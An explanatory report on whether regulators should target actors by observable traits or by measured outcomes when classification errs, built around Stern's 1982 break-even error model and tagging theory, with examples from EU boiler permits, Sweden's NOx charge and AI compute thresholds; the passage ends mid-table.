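# Regulating by characteristics or by outcomes when classification is imperfect

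## Two ways to choose whom to regulate, and the errors that matter

Governments often want to restrain a harm that only some of the people or firms in a field will cause. They can use a characteristic-based rule, which applies to actors or products with a particular trait, such as the size of a factory or the age of a driver. Or they can use an outcome-based rule, which applies to everyone and taxes, charges or restricts them according to measured results, such as income, emissions or harm. Officials face this choice in tax policy, welfare benefits, pollution control and, more recently, the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI). The better choice in each field depends heavily on how often the regulator puts an actor in the wrong group.

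### A licence and a charge

Industrial boilers illustrate both rules. Article 4 of EUR-Lex's *Directive 2010/75/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) requires European Union member states to ensure that nobody runs an installation without a permit, meaning a written authorisation to operate. A list of activities determines which installations are covered. In the 2010 text of *Directive 2010/75/EU*, the first entry is the burning of fuel in installations with a total rated thermal input of 50 megawatts (MW) or more. Rated input is a trait that engineers fix when they design the boiler, and it stays the same whether the boiler runs clean, runs dirty or stands idle. A 60 MW plant therefore needs a permit even if it emits far less than a 45 MW plant, which falls outside that entry.

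Sweden also charges boiler operators that produce heat or power for the nitrogen oxides they emit, gases that acidify lakes and harm people's lungs. *The Environmental Charge on Emissions of Nitrogen Oxides in Energy Production Act* (Swedish Code of Statutes, 1990) sets the charge at 50 kronor (SEK) per kilogram. Operators who measure continuously with approved equipment may pay for their measured emissions. Those without such equipment pay on a standard rate of 0.25 grams per megajoule of fuel, about five times the average for plants in the scheme, which gives them good reason to install a meter.

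The money then goes back to the same operators in proportion to the energy they produce. In 2024, according to the Swedish Environmental Protection Agency's annual results, *Kväveoxidavgiften* (2025), 288 plants emitted about 11,453 tonnes, owed about SEK 573 million and received a refund of SEK 8.61 per megawatt-hour (MWh). Nobody has to decide beforehand which plants are dirty, because each plant's net payment depends on how much it emits and produces. If two plants each deliver 50,000 MWh in the year, both get back about SEK 430,000. One that emits 5,000 kilograms pays SEK 250,000 and finishes about SEK 180,000 ahead, while one that emits 15,000 kilograms pays SEK 750,000 and finishes about SEK 320,000 behind.

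Both examples mix the two rules. A trait decides who needs a European permit, but the permit's conditions include emission limits, which regulate outcomes. The Swedish charge covers only units that produce at least 25 gigawatt-hours a year, which is a cut-off by size. The OECD's *Innovation Effects of the Swedish NOx Charge* attributes this limited coverage to high monitoring costs. The Swedish agency describes the charge as a complement to the permits that the same plants already hold. Comparing the two rules in their pure form is still useful. The economist Nicholas Stern did so for taxes in *Optimum Taxation with Errors in Administration* (1982), on the ground that polar cases are of interest and that setting up two systems at once costs more than setting up one.

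The Swedish charge has the form of a corrective tax, also called a Pigouvian tax after Arthur Pigou. Such a tax applies to an activity that harms outsiders, and its rate ideally equals the damage from one more unit of that activity. Suppose a kilogram of emissions does SEK 50 of damage and the tax is SEK 50. A firm that can avoid emitting the kilogram for SEK 30 will do so. If avoiding it would cost SEK 80, the firm will emit and pay the tax, which is the right result because preventing SEK 50 of damage is not worth SEK 80. The regulator needs an estimate of the damage and a working meter, but it does not need to know which firms can reduce emissions cheaply.

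An income tax is also outcome-based, but it lacks this advantage because society wants more income, and taxing it discourages some useful work. This difference matters when someone applies a result about taxes to pollution or other harms.

### Why perfect classification would be best

A regulator that knew for certain which plants were dangerous could require precautions from all of those plants and no others before any damage occurred. Safe operators would bear no cost. An outcome-based rule could at best match this, and only if the regulator measured outcomes accurately and set the right rate.

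The same holds for taxes. A government that knew everyone's earning ability could give each person a fixed grant or a fixed bill. The amount would not change with effort, so nobody would work less because of it. But earning ability is hard to find out, and Stern points out that people have an incentive to hide it. He cites James Mirrlees's result that the ideal scheme would probably leave skilled people worse off than unskilled ones, so any skilled person who understood the scheme would try to look unskilled.

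So real authorities use proxies, observable traits that roughly correlate with what they care about. How well this works depends on the trait. Stern expected small errors in sorting people by age and large ones in sorting them by some index of "natural ability". One of his British examples was a grant that varied with whether a woman with dependants had a man living with her permanently, which officials can easily get wrong.

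*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, calls thresholds "imperfect proxies" because they must rest on a measurable quantity even where nobody can fully measure the risk. It adds that most risks vary continuously, while a threshold makes a sharp break. For example, a 50 MW threshold would separate a 49 MW boiler from a nearly identical 51 MW one.

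In the Swedish records, industry is a rough proxy for a plant's emissions. Plants in the wood industry emitted on average 0.321 kilograms per MWh in 2024, compared with 0.130 in the chemical industry, but every industry in the scheme had some units that received money on balance and some that paid. An official without meters might reasonably treat wood-industry plants as the dirty ones, and would then burden clean units in the wood industry and excuse dirty ones in the chemical industry.

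Measured outcomes contain errors too. The Swedish EPA judged that 19 of the 288 plants had not followed all the measurement rules in 2024, mostly because of lapses in their monthly instrument checks. According to its guidance, *Environmental charge for emissions of nitrogen oxides*, an accredited laboratory compares each plant's equipment with the laboratory's own readings at least once a year, officials audit plants on site, and the agency can correct a charge up to six years back. A meter that reads 3% too high raises the bill by only 3%, whereas misclassification imposes the whole duty on a plant that should be exempt or exempts a plant that should bear it.

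### Counting the errors

A regulator who sorts actors into risky and safe can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a safe actor treated as risky, and a false negative is a risky actor treated as safe. The false positive rate, α, is the share of safe actors who are misclassified, and the false negative rate, β, is the share of risky actors who are misclassified. Because the two groups are seldom the same size, the regulator also needs the base rate, π, which is the share of all actors who are in fact risky.

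Take 1,000 firms, of which 100 are risky, so that π = 0.1. The regulator errs 10% of the time in each direction.

| | Flagged as risky | Treated as safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky firms | 90 (caught) | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Safe firms | 90 (false positives) | 810 (rightly left alone) | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

The regulator catches nine risky firms in ten. Yet half of the 180 firms it flags are safe, because a tenth of a large group can be as many firms as nine tenths of a small one. It is easy to slide from "90% of risky firms get a flag" to "90% of flagged firms are risky", and the second statement is false here. The right figure comes from Bayes' rule:

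share of flagged actors who are risky = π(1 − β) / [π(1 − β) + (1 − π)α]

If only 1% of the 1,000 firms were risky, a regulator that still misclassified 10% of risky firms and 10% of safe ones would flag 9 risky firms and 99 safe ones. Only about 8% of the flagged firms would be risky. If half of all firms were risky, the same error rates would make that share 90%.

Classification error, δ, is the share of all actors whom the regulator puts in the wrong group, or πβ + (1 − π)α. In the table it is 100 firms out of 1,000, or 10%. When the two error rates are equal, δ equals both of them, so one number is enough. But δ can be misleading when they differ, because a regulator who declared all 1,000 firms safe without looking at any would misclassify only the 100 risky ones and would also have a δ of 10%.

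With two groups and equal error rates, a classification with δ = 0.5 carries no information. The regulator would flag 50 of the 100 risky firms and 450 of the 900 safe ones, so risky firms would make up 10% of the flagged group, the same as their share of the population. Tossing a coin for each firm would do as well. Above 0.5, the classification is informative again if the regulator swaps the labels. A classification that is wrong 90% of the time is then as useful as one that is wrong 10% of the time, which is why Stern's results are symmetrical around 0.5.

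This reading of 0.5 depends on treating the groups symmetrically. In general, a flag carries no information when risky and safe actors are equally likely to be flagged, that is, when α + β = 1. A regulator who flags a random fifth of the firms has α = 0.2 and β = 0.8. Its δ of 26% looks far better than a coin toss, even though the regulator learns nothing about any firm. Declaring every actor safe (α = 0, β = 1) also meets this condition.

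### What a mistake costs

Missing a danger and imposing a needless burden are different errors, so counting errors does not show which rule is better. Economists compare the two using social welfare, a single measure based on how well off each person is. Stern's objective was an increasing function of people's utilities, usually their sum. For a harmful activity, a simple version is the harm a rule prevents minus the cost of the precautions.

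Suppose each risky firm in the table would do harm worth 100, and precautions cost any firm 20 and stop the harm completely. Perfect classification prevents 10,000 of harm at a cost of 2,000, a net gain of 8,000. The regulator in the table prevents 9,000 at a cost of 3,600, a net gain of 5,400. Its errors lose 2,600, of which 800 comes from the ten missed firms and 1,800 from the ninety wrongly flagged ones. A missed firm costs four times as much as a wrongly flagged one, but the false positives account for most of the loss because there are nine times as many of them. If the harm per risky firm were 1,000, the ten missed firms would cost 9,800 and the false positives would still cost 1,800. The same errors can therefore be tolerable in one field but not in another where each risky firm would do more harm.

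The seriousness of a mistake also depends on whom it affects. In a tax system, the worst error is to charge a poor person the tax meant for a rich one, and that error counts heavily in a measure of welfare that gives extra weight to the worst off.

### Traits and outcomes in AI

For AI models, the trait that lawmakers have used most is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Totals are written as powers of ten, so 10^26 FLOP is a one followed by 26 zeros. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a model or its developer has extra legal duties, and the European Union is among the jurisdictions that have set one. Bommasani and colleagues observe that policymakers have used training compute as a proxy for some mixture of greater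 capabilities, greater risk of misuse and greater harm downstream. But compute measures scale, and two models of equal scale can have very different effects.

The closest thing to an outcome-based rule is usage monitoring, in which a provider or regulator observes what people and software do with a deployed AI system. Usage is closer to the harm than a model's characteristics are, but it can be observed only later. Bommasani and colleagues stress that a developer can estimate training compute before training begins, whereas a model's effect on the public cannot be known until people are using it. A duty that applies during training therefore cannot depend on that effect.

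A regulator who acts on a trait thus gains time but gives up accuracy. The break-even error rate, δ̂, is the classification error at which characteristic-based and outcome-based rules give equal social welfare. Below it, the characteristic-based rule is better. Stern computed δ̂ for a simple tax system and got values from 0.065 to 0.393, depending on how strongly society dislikes inequality.

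## Stern's 1982 model: the error rate at which two tax systems are equally good

To compute a break-even error rate, Stern needed a model simple enough for a computer to find the best version of each tax system. He built on Martin Feldstein's *On the optimal progressivity of the income tax* (1973), which has only two kinds of worker, and added a government office that classifies the workers, sometimes wrongly. The characteristic-based rule is a fixed grant or tax that depends on the group the office assigns a person to. The outcome-based rule is an income tax with the same schedule for everyone.

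### Two kinds of worker and an office that sorts them

Workers are either skilled or unskilled, and in the main calculations there are equal numbers of each. They have the same tastes and differ only in how much an hour of their work produces. Employers can see how productive each worker is and set hourly wages to match. The office that pays the grants is separate from the employers and has to judge for itself who is skilled.

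Each worker chooses how long to work, subject to the budget constraint

C = (1 − t)wL + G

where C is consumption, w is the hourly wage, L is hours of work, t is a flat tax rate on earnings and G is the grant. Someone who works 30 hours at a wage of 20, pays 25% tax and receives a grant of 100 can consume 0.75 × 600 + 100 = 550. The tax reduces the reward for an extra hour of work, but the grant does not. A negative G is a lump-sum tax, meaning a bill of a fixed size.

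The government sets one grant, G_S, for people it classifies as skilled and another, G_N, for people it classifies as unskilled. It would usually like G_N to be larger, but it misclassifies a share δ of each group. This creates four groups: skilled workers who get G_S, skilled workers who wrongly get G_N, unskilled workers who get G_N, and unskilled workers who wrongly get G_S. People in the last group have low wages and also receive the smaller grant, or even have to pay a lump-sum tax. The government knows δ because it can check a sample of cases thoroughly, but it does not know which people it has misclassified.

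With equal groups and equal error rates, the government's own budget is

G_S + G_N = tY − R

where Y is the output of one skilled and one unskilled worker together and R is the revenue that the state needs for other purposes. δ does not appear here, because for every skilled worker who wrongly draws G_N there is an unskilled worker who wrongly draws G_S. Errors cost the treasury nothing directly. They matter because the money goes to the wrong people, and because the government then changes t and the grants to limit the damage.

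Stern allows the system of grants by type to include a flat tax on earnings because employers can deduct a flat percentage at source without anybody recording each person's total earnings. A tax whose rate varies with income requires those records.

### How much the government minds inequality

The government chooses t and the grants to make social welfare, W, as high as possible:

W = (1/ν) × [(1 − δ)V(S, G_S)^ν + δV(S, G_N)^ν + (1 − δ)V(N, G_N)^ν + δV(N, G_S)^ν]

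For example, V(N, G_S) is the highest utility that an unskilled worker who receives the skilled workers' grant can reach at the after-tax wage. The formula raises the utility of each of the four kinds of people to the power ν, weights the results in proportion to their numbers, and adds them up.

The parameter ν measures how much the government dislikes inequality, with lower values meaning stronger dislike. At ν = 1 the government simply adds utilities. Slack (2016), in *Essays on Categorical and Universal Welfare Provision*, describes ν as a concern for equality beyond the concern that arises because extra income means less to people who have more. In Stern's model, extra income does not mean less to people who have more at ν = 1 if their wage is the same, because for a given wage utility rises in proportion to "full income", the grant plus what a person could earn by working every available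 hour.

If two people have the same wage but one has half the full income of the other, an extra unit of income counts equally at ν = 1 whichever of them gets it. When the poorer person gets it, it counts about 2% more at ν = 0.97, four times as much at ν = −1, and eight times as much at ν = −2. As ν falls without limit, only the worst-off person counts, an objective economists call maxi-min.

Stern used ν = −1 for his "base run", having argued in earlier work that this value leads to realistic policies on saving and taxation. He used 0.97 for the nearly indifferent government because his algorithm had trouble converging at exactly 1. In the base run, R is zero, and the production function gives skilled workers twice the wage of unskilled ones when both groups work the same number of hours. The elasticity of substitution between consumption and leisure is 0.5. It measures how readily people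 swap one for the other when the wage changes, and its value is close to the 0.4 that Stern had calculated in *On the Specification of Models of Optimum Income Taxation* from other economists' estimates of labour supply.

Utilities have no natural unit, so Stern converted social welfare into consumption. A welfare level of 0.2 means society is as well off as it would be if everyone consumed 0.2 and nobody had to work. We can then read differences between systems as percentages of consumption.

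### Four systems compared

Grants made without any errors produce the best possible outcome, which economists call the first best. The flat tax is then zero, because fixed grants and fixed bills can do all the redistribution without making work less rewarding. In the base run, the first best leaves unskilled workers slightly better off than skilled ones, as in Mirrlees's result.

Under lump-sum taxation with errors, the office misclassifies some people. The government then usually wants a positive flat tax as well, because this tax takes more from high earners however the office has classified them.

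A non-linear income tax ignores the files altogether. The government publishes one schedule, of any shape it likes, and people place themselves on it by deciding how much to earn. Its weakness is that a skilled worker can imitate an unskilled one. If skilled people earn twice as much per hour, they can match an unskilled worker's income in half the time and enjoy the extra leisure. The government can therefore redistribute only up to the point at which skilled workers would rather do this than earn their usual income. Writing h for the unskilled wage divided by the skilled wage, the condition is

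U(C_S, L_S) ≥ U(C_N, hL_N)

The left side is a skilled worker's utility from the consumption and hours intended for skilled workers. The right side is the same worker's utility from earning the unskilled income in the shorter time hL_N. Whenever skilled wages are higher, any common schedule that satisfies this condition leaves skilled workers better off than unskilled ones, so the income tax cannot redistribute as much as the first best.

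This condition also led to a result that Stern had not set out to find. In his model, the best marginal tax rate (the tax on the last unit earned) is negative for the highest earner, whereas earlier theory held that it should be zero. When skilled people work more, they make unskilled labour more productive and raise its relative wage. Skilled people would then have to work longer to imitate unskilled ones, which makes imitation less tempting and justifies a small subsidy to skilled work. In a run with an elasticity of 0.7, the best schedule subsidised the skilled at about 6% at the margin and taxed the unskilled at about 29%. Fixing the top rate at zero instead hardly changed welfare.

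A linear income tax is cruder, because everyone pays the same flat rate and receives the same grant. It is the lump-sum system with G_S = G_N, and the government can run it without records of people's skills or total incomes.

### Why there must be a break-even rate

With δ = 0, the lump-sum system reaches the first best, and no income tax can do better. With δ = 0.5, the classification carries no information, so if the grants differed, skilled and unskilled workers would have the same even chance of receiving the larger one. The government would presumably do better to pay everyone the same grant, which turns the system into the linear income tax. Stern could not prove this for every case because of the ways labour supply might respond, but in his computations the two optimal grants were equal at δ = 0.5.

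A government with a grant office can also disregard the files at any other error rate and pay everyone equally. So lump-sum taxation never does worse than the linear income tax. It starts at the first best and ends at the linear tax, and the non-linear income tax lies between these two levels. Somewhere between δ = 0 and δ = 0.5 the lump-sum system must therefore fall to the level of the non-linear tax. That point is the break-even error rate:

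W_lump-sum(δ̂) = W_income tax

The exception is a government that wants very little redistribution. It could reach the first best with an income tax, because skilled workers who give up only a little have no reason to imitate unskilled ones. The lump-sum system would then be no better even with perfect classification, and any error would make it worse than the income tax. This cannot happen in the runs below, because their welfare function treats the two groups alike and so calls for substantial redistribution.

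### The base run

The following table gives welfare levels for ν = −1. The overall levels and the individual levels under the grant systems and the linear tax are Stern's or follow directly from his figures. The individual levels without taxation and under the non-linear tax come from solving his equations with his base-run values.

| System | Unskilled | Skilled | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
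| No taxation | 0.141 | 0.265 | 0.184 |
| Linear income tax | 0.168 | 0.233 | 0.195 |
| Lump-sum, 20% misclassified | 0.207 (0.137 if misclassified) | 0.206 (0.268 if misclassified) | 0.201 |
| Lump-sum, 10% misclassified | 0.218 (0.129 if misclassified) | 0.200 (0.280 if misclassified) | 0.205 |
| Non-linear income tax | 0.192 | 0.221 | 0.205 |
| Lump-sum, no errors (first best) | 0.224 | 0.197 | 0.209 |

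Moving from no taxation to the first best raises welfare by 13.6%, compared with 11.4% for the non-linear income tax and only 6.0% for the linear tax. If the office misclassifies 20% of people, welfare is 4.0% below the first best and also lower than under the non-linear tax. With 10% errors, the lump-sum system gives the same welfare as the non-linear tax to three decimals, but it is slightly worse. The two systems are equally good at an error rate of δ̂ = 0.087, or about one person in eleven, and above that rate the non-linear tax is better.

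That is a demanding standard, since tossing a coin for each person would give an error rate of 50%. Part of the reason is that the income tax already secures most of the available gain. Perfect classification adds only about 2% of consumption to that, so a modest number of mistakes can cancel the advantage.

The other part of the reason is that the scheme, although intended to help unskilled workers, leaves some of them worse off than they would be with no tax system. When 10% of people are in the wrong group, the tenth of unskilled workers whom the office misclassifies each end up at 0.129 (the bracketed figure in the table), compared with 0.141 if there were no taxes.

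With ν = −1, these people weigh heavily in the total. For Stern's utility function, social welfare in the base run works out as the harmonic mean of the individual levels, an average that lies closer to the low values than the ordinary one does. (For 0.1 and 0.3, the ordinary average is 0.2 and the harmonic mean is 0.15.) With 20% errors the calculation is

1/W = ½ × (0.8/0.207 + 0.2/0.137 + 0.8/0.206 + 0.2/0.268) = 4.98

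which gives W = 0.201. The lucky skilled workers at 0.268 do raise the average, but by much less than the unlucky unskilled workers at 0.137 pull it down.

Under the lump-sum system, reducing classification errors from 20% to 10% raises welfare by about 2% of consumption, so a government committed to that system could spend up to roughly that much on more careful sorting. The gains are smaller at higher error rates, and going from 50% to 40% is worth less than half a percent.

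### Why aversion to inequality lowers the break-even rate

The break-even rate changes a great deal with ν.

| ν | Extra weight on someone with half the full income | δ̂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 1.02 times | 0.393 |
| −1 | 4 times | 0.087 |
| −2 | 8 times | 0.065 |
| Maxi-min | Only the worst-off count | 0 |

A government that hardly minds inequality can tolerate an office that is wrong almost 40% of the time. It still wants to move money to unskilled workers, because in this model money raises the utility of low-wage people more. But it cares about the average result, so it doesn't much mind if some unskilled people receive a tax bill meant for skilled ones. At a 20% error rate, its welfare is only about 0.6% below its first best.

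Such a government even responds to errors by making the two grants more unequal. At ν = 0.97, the gap between G_N and G_S grows from 0.46 with no errors to 0.80 when 30% of people are misclassified. Errors weaken the transfer because some of the money goes to skilled workers and some of the tax falls on unskilled ones. The government probably widens the gap to make up for part of this. The poorest people in such a society are very poor, but their poverty carries very little weight when ν = 0.97.

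At ν = −1 or −2 the government strongly wants to protect unskilled people misclassified as skilled. It can raise G_S, but that leaves less money for everyone classified as unskilled. It can also raise the flat tax, which collects more from high earners but discourages work. Slack notes that the best flat rate in Stern's simulations tends to rise with either kind of error, and links this to the need to keep the grant for those classified as skilled from becoming negative. When 20% of people are in the wrong group, the best flat rate is about 2% for ν = 0.97 and about 37% for ν = −2. For an inequality-averse government, errors therefore do harm both through the people it misses and through the measures it takes to protect them.

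A maxi-min government considers only the welfare of the worst-off person. If G_S is even slightly smaller than G_N, that person is an unskilled worker in the wrong group, however few such workers there are. The government will raise G_S until the two grants are equal, which makes the system a linear income tax. In Stern's calculation, which used ν = −50 as an approximation to maxi-min, welfare drops from 0.209 to 0.177 as soon as errors appear, while the non-linear income tax gives 0.200. The break-even error rate is therefore zero, and a maxi-min government should give up classification if there is any chance of a mistake.

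The break-even error rate of 0.087 depends on a government's views about fairness, so two governments with equally competent offices could reach opposite conclusions about which tax system is better. The economic parameters also matter, although apparently less. Interpolating between Stern's published welfare levels for ν = −1 suggests a break-even rate of about 0.11 if the elasticity of substitution is 0.7, because an income tax does more damage when people cut their hours more readily. It suggests a rate of about 0.07 if the state needs revenue of 0.1, which is between 14% and 20% of output.

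### If the office never misclassifies the unskilled

The more harmful mistake is to tax an unskilled worker as skilled. It may also be the rarer one, because misclassified unskilled workers lose money and can appeal, while skilled workers gain from the mistake and will probably keep quiet. Stern therefore ran a version in which every misclassified unskilled worker appeals successfully, so only skilled workers are ever in the wrong group.

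The break-even rate then rises from 0.087 to 0.285 for ν = −1 and from 0.065 to about 0.24 for ν = −2 (Stern gives 0.240 in the results section and 0.230 in the concluding remarks). For ν = 0.97, the lump-sum system is better than the income tax no matter how many skilled workers the office misclassifies.

These higher rates are shares of skilled workers only. Skilled workers are half the population, so a rate of 0.285 puts about 14% of all people in the wrong group, compared with 8.7% when errors fall equally on both groups. The tolerable number of mistakes therefore rises by nearly two thirds, a substantial increase, but much smaller than a direct comparison of the two rates suggests.

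Classification also remains informative at higher error rates when unskilled workers are never misclassified. Everyone labelled "skilled" is then skilled, even if the office mislabels half of the skilled workers, whereas errors in both directions would make the labels meaningless at δ = 0.5. The government can therefore safely impose a large lump-sum tax on those labelled "skilled", so the lump-sum system always beats the linear income tax in this version.

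An office with a 12% error rate would therefore fail the base-run test if its mistakes fell evenly on both groups, but would pass if all its mistakes were skilled workers classified as unskilled and so treated too generously. Appeals can move an office from the first case to the second if the people who need them use them. The next section covers unequal errors in general and the possibility that skilled workers deliberately pass for unskilled.

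### Treating identical people differently

Some people would object to the lump-sum system even at an error rate below δ̂, because it violates horizontal equity, the principle that the state should treat identical people identically. Two identical unskilled workers can receive different grants if one of them is misclassified. With 10% errors in the base run, one has a welfare level of 0.218 and the other 0.129. An income tax satisfies the principle, since identical people face the same schedule and make the same choice.

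The social welfare function does not capture this objection. Its total reflects how badly off the second worker is, but it would be the same if that worker were equally badly off for some other reason and had no twin who was treated better. Stern accepted that anyone who cares about horizontal equity would find his comparison too favorable to the lump-sum system.

If identical people must always be treated identically, the government must set G_S = G_N whenever δ is above zero, which brings it back to the linear income tax. In the base run with 10% errors, the resulting loss is about 5% of consumption, and Stern puts the loss in general at 5% or 10%. The government has to accept this loss, which seems large, only if it cannot observe personal incomes and so has no alternative to equal grants. If it can observe them, it can use a non-linear income tax, which also treats identical people identically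 and gives slightly higher welfare than the lump-sum system with 10% errors. Even compared with an error-free lump-sum system, the non-linear tax loses only about 2%.

A softer version of the principle would allow some unequal treatment if the gain were large enough. Stern sketched a version that subtracts from social welfare a penalty based on the gap between the two unskilled workers and the number of people in the wrong group. He left the form of the penalty open and reported doubts about the approach. One was that a person should decide whether horizontal equity is a serious principle, then either impose equal grants or forget about it. Another was that one can weigh horizontal equity against social welfare without combining them in a single formula.

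Actual tax systems suggest that many people hold such a principle. Standard theory recommends using a wide range of tags, the observable traits that decide who receives a benefit or bears a duty, but governments use few of them. In *Why do we Redistribute so Much but Tag so Little?*, Weinzierl explains this by adding to the usual welfare function the old idea that taxes should demand an equal sacrifice from everyone. His simulations reproduce three features of US policy at once: substantial redistribution, no taxes that depend on gender, race or height, and special treatment for blind people. Equal sacrifice differs from horizontal equity, and it limits the use of tags even when the government applies them without error. A regulator might therefore have to reject a tag whose error rate is well below δ̂.

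### What the result depends on

Four assumptions do most of the work, and relaxing them would move the break-even rate in different directions.

In the model, the government measures everyone's income perfectly and only the grant office makes mistakes, which favours the income tax. Stern acknowledged that people have reason to misreport their incomes and that a non-linear tax depends on those reports, whereas employers can collect a linear tax at source. A government that could not trust personal income records at all would realistically have to choose between classification and the linear tax, and the lump-sum system beats the linear tax at any error rate below 0.5. Most governments are between these extremes, so their break-even rate should be between 0.087 and 0.5 if everything else is as in the base run. The theory of harmful activities later in the report allows outcomes to be measured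 imperfectly.

The error rates are also mostly fixed. They do not rise when the government widens the gap between the grants, although a wider gap gives skilled workers a stronger reason to seek the wrong label. Incentives affect the errors only in the version with successful appeals, and that version includes only the incentive that helps the lump-sum system. If skilled workers tried to mislead the office, errors would increase as the government tried to redistribute more.

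Stern's model assumes that administrative costs are the same for both systems, so they drop out of the comparison. Stern saw no good way to estimate them, but he pointed out that anyone who had estimates could combine them with his welfare levels. The break-even rate is sensitive to these costs, again because the two systems are so close in welfare. In the base run, if the grant office cost more to run than the income tax by 1% of consumption, the break-even rate would fall from about 9% to about 4%. If the income tax cost more by the same amount, the rate would rise to about 14%. A regulator that knew its error rate exactly could therefore still choose the wrong system if it misjudged the running costs.

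Finally, the government in the model must choose one system or the other. Stern agreed that without administrative costs a mixture would do better than either. Nearly all states use both, taxing incomes and paying grants to people with particular traits. For them, δ̂ does not determine whether to classify people at all, because even an error-prone label may be useful if an income tax limits how much depends on that label.

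## Theory of imperfect tags: unequal errors, false reporting and combined schemes

Most other work on tags studies governments that both classify people and tax their earnings, and it uses a separate error rate for each kind of misclassification. Some of it also allows for people lying about or changing the trait used to classify them once money depends on it.

### What a tag saves and what errors cost

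In a 1978 paper on tagging, George Akerlof explained why a government would want tags. Suppose average income is 100 and the government wants to guarantee everyone 40. If it cannot tell who is needy, it has to pay 40 to each person, which takes a 40% tax on all earnings. If only a tenth of people are needy and all of them have a tag, it can pay them alone. That costs 4 per head, so a 4% tax is enough, and a 6% tax would raise the payment to 60. A tag therefore lets the government give more to the needy at a lower marginal tax rate, which discourages work less.

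A false positive here is a false award of the tag, and a false negative is a false rejection. With 10% errors of each kind, 18% of people would have the tag, as in the earlier example of 1,000 firms, and the tax would rise from 4% to 7.2%, far below 40%. But 1% of people would be needy and get nothing. The government doesn't know who they are, so it can help them only by paying everyone who lacks a tag. If it pays 20 to everybody and another 20 to tagged people, the tax rises to 23.6%, and most of the increase from 4% comes from protecting people against wrong tags.

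Akerlof's model allows only one of the two errors. According to *Imperfect Tagging Revisited* (Rehn, 2007), the office in that model may overlook some disabled people but never tags an able one. Stern's version with successful appeals has only the opposite error, false awards. Because everyone tagged in Akerlof's model is disabled, the government can fully replace their lost income without paying any able person to stay at home.

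### Keeping a reason to work on both sides of the tag

Parsons (1996), in *Imperfect 'tagging' in social insurance programs*, allowed both errors. The government in his model sees whether each person has a tag and whether each person works, so it can set four payments. In his numerical example, which Rehn reproduces, 80% of people can work and each of them produces 1. The other 20% cannot work, and the office makes 20% errors in each direction. The best programme gives people these levels of consumption:

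| | Tagged | Untagged |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.996 | 0.819 |
| Not working | 0.604 | 0.497 |

Work is unpleasant, and in this example a person needs about 65% more consumption to be willing to work. In each column, workers receive exactly that much more than non-workers. Surprisingly, people whom the office has labelled unable to work but who work anyway receive 0.996. If they received only 0.819, like other workers, they would be better off stopping work and taking the 0.604. Parsons points out that the American disability programme has no such premium.

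Tagged people get more than untagged people of the same work status, although both groups receive an average of 0.8 per person. This is possible because workers need larger payments than non-workers, and only half of the tagged people work, compared with 94% of the untagged.

Without a tag, workers in the example would get 0.868 and everyone else 0.527. Introducing the tag gives a disabled person who receives it about 15% more, and one whom the office overlooks about 6% less. A tag that is right four times in five produces an overall gain worth about 0.4% of consumption, less than a quarter of the 1.8% that a perfect tag would produce.

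Rehn found an exception to Parsons's rule. If false awards are rare and work is very unpleasant, it is better to let the few able people with tags stop working, because the premiums needed to keep them at work would cost too much. If false awards are common, this policy is the worst of the three he compared, because a large part of the workforce stops working.

Rehn's remaining policy pays all workers the same, whether or not they have a tag, and still gives every able person a reason to work. The single wage then limits what any non-worker can receive, tagged or not. The best programme pays all non-workers equally, so the tag has no effect on payments. A government that objects to unequal pay for equal work therefore also loses the use of the tag for people who cannot work.

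### A universal benefit with a top-up

Slack and Ulph (2014), in *Optimal Universal and Categorical Benefits with Classification Errors and Imperfect Enforcement*, studied a more familiar arrangement, in which everyone receives a universal benefit and people who are judged unable to work in a test also receive a categorical benefit. People who can work differ in how much they can earn. The government divides a fixed budget between the two benefits to maximize total utility, with no extra aversion to inequality.

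The results depend on whether officials check what recipients do afterwards. If nobody checks, every able person applies, since a successful applicant can take the money and keep working. The categorical benefit is then worth paying only if the test does better than chance at distinguishing people who can work from people who cannot. Both false acceptances and false rejections reduce welfare. If the test rejects anyone who cannot work, the government should also pay a universal benefit, because otherwise those people would have nothing to live on.

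If officials perfectly enforce the condition that recipients do not work, people with good wages do not apply. The only applicants are people who are unable to work and people whose wages are so low that they would give up their jobs for the benefit. Because applicants sort themselves this way before officials test anyone, the categorical benefit is worth paying even if the test picks recipients at random.

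More false awards can then raise welfare. Slack and Ulph show that, on average, an extra unit of income does more good for the able applicants whom the office turns away than for the people who receive the benefit. The rejected applicants have low wages and get only the universal benefit. A wrongly awarded payment therefore goes to someone poor, and the government pays for it by cutting a universal benefit that also goes to the rich. In their numerical example about 5% of people cannot work, and the budget is a tenth of the average wage. With no false rejections, welfare relative to a perfect test is as follows:

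| False award rate | Nobody checks | Officials enforce the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 20% | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| 40% | 0.993 | 1.002 |
| 60% | 0.992 | 1.005 |
| 80% | 0.991 | 1.009 |

Slack and Ulph take this as support for the political theorist Robert Goodin's advice to "err on the side of kindness". An easier test produces fewer false rejections and more false awards, and with full enforcement both changes can help. The published version, *Optimal universal and categorical benefit provision with classification errors and imperfect enforcement* (2017), has the same result.

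The gain is below 1%, though, and appears only at high false award rates. It also depends on the model's fixed benefit budget, which does not shrink when able people stop working to keep a benefit and so stop paying income tax. A real treasury would lose that revenue, and the loss could easily exceed the gain.

### When people report their own class

So far the office's errors have been accidental. But tax authorities often ask firms to classify themselves, for example by declaring what kind of spending they do, and a firm will choose its answer with the consequences in mind. In *Optimal Hybrid Tax Enforcement*, Hämäläinen, Ferraz and Castillo Ramos (2026) worked out how much this self-reported data is worth to the authority.

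In their model, each firm reports its profit and its class. The authority announces a profit cutoff and audits half of the reports below it. A firm caught under-reporting pays twice the tax it evaded, so on average a firm gains nothing by under-reporting below the cutoff. A firm whose true profit is above the cutoff reports exactly the cutoff and avoids an audit. The tax gap is the tax firms owe but do not pay.

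Classes help because their typical profits differ. If most firms in a class earn a lot, a higher cutoff forces many of them to declare more and adds only a few low reports to audit. But a firm in that class can then claim to belong to a class with a lower cutoff and report a lower profit to match. To stop this, the authority must either audit the profit or verify the class for every report below the highest cutoff. In the calibrated example, three classes are equally common, the enforcement budget is 0.050, and verifying a class costs 3% as much as auditing a profit.

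| Use of the class data | Profit cutoffs in the three classes | Spending on profit audits | Spending on verifying classes | Tax gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
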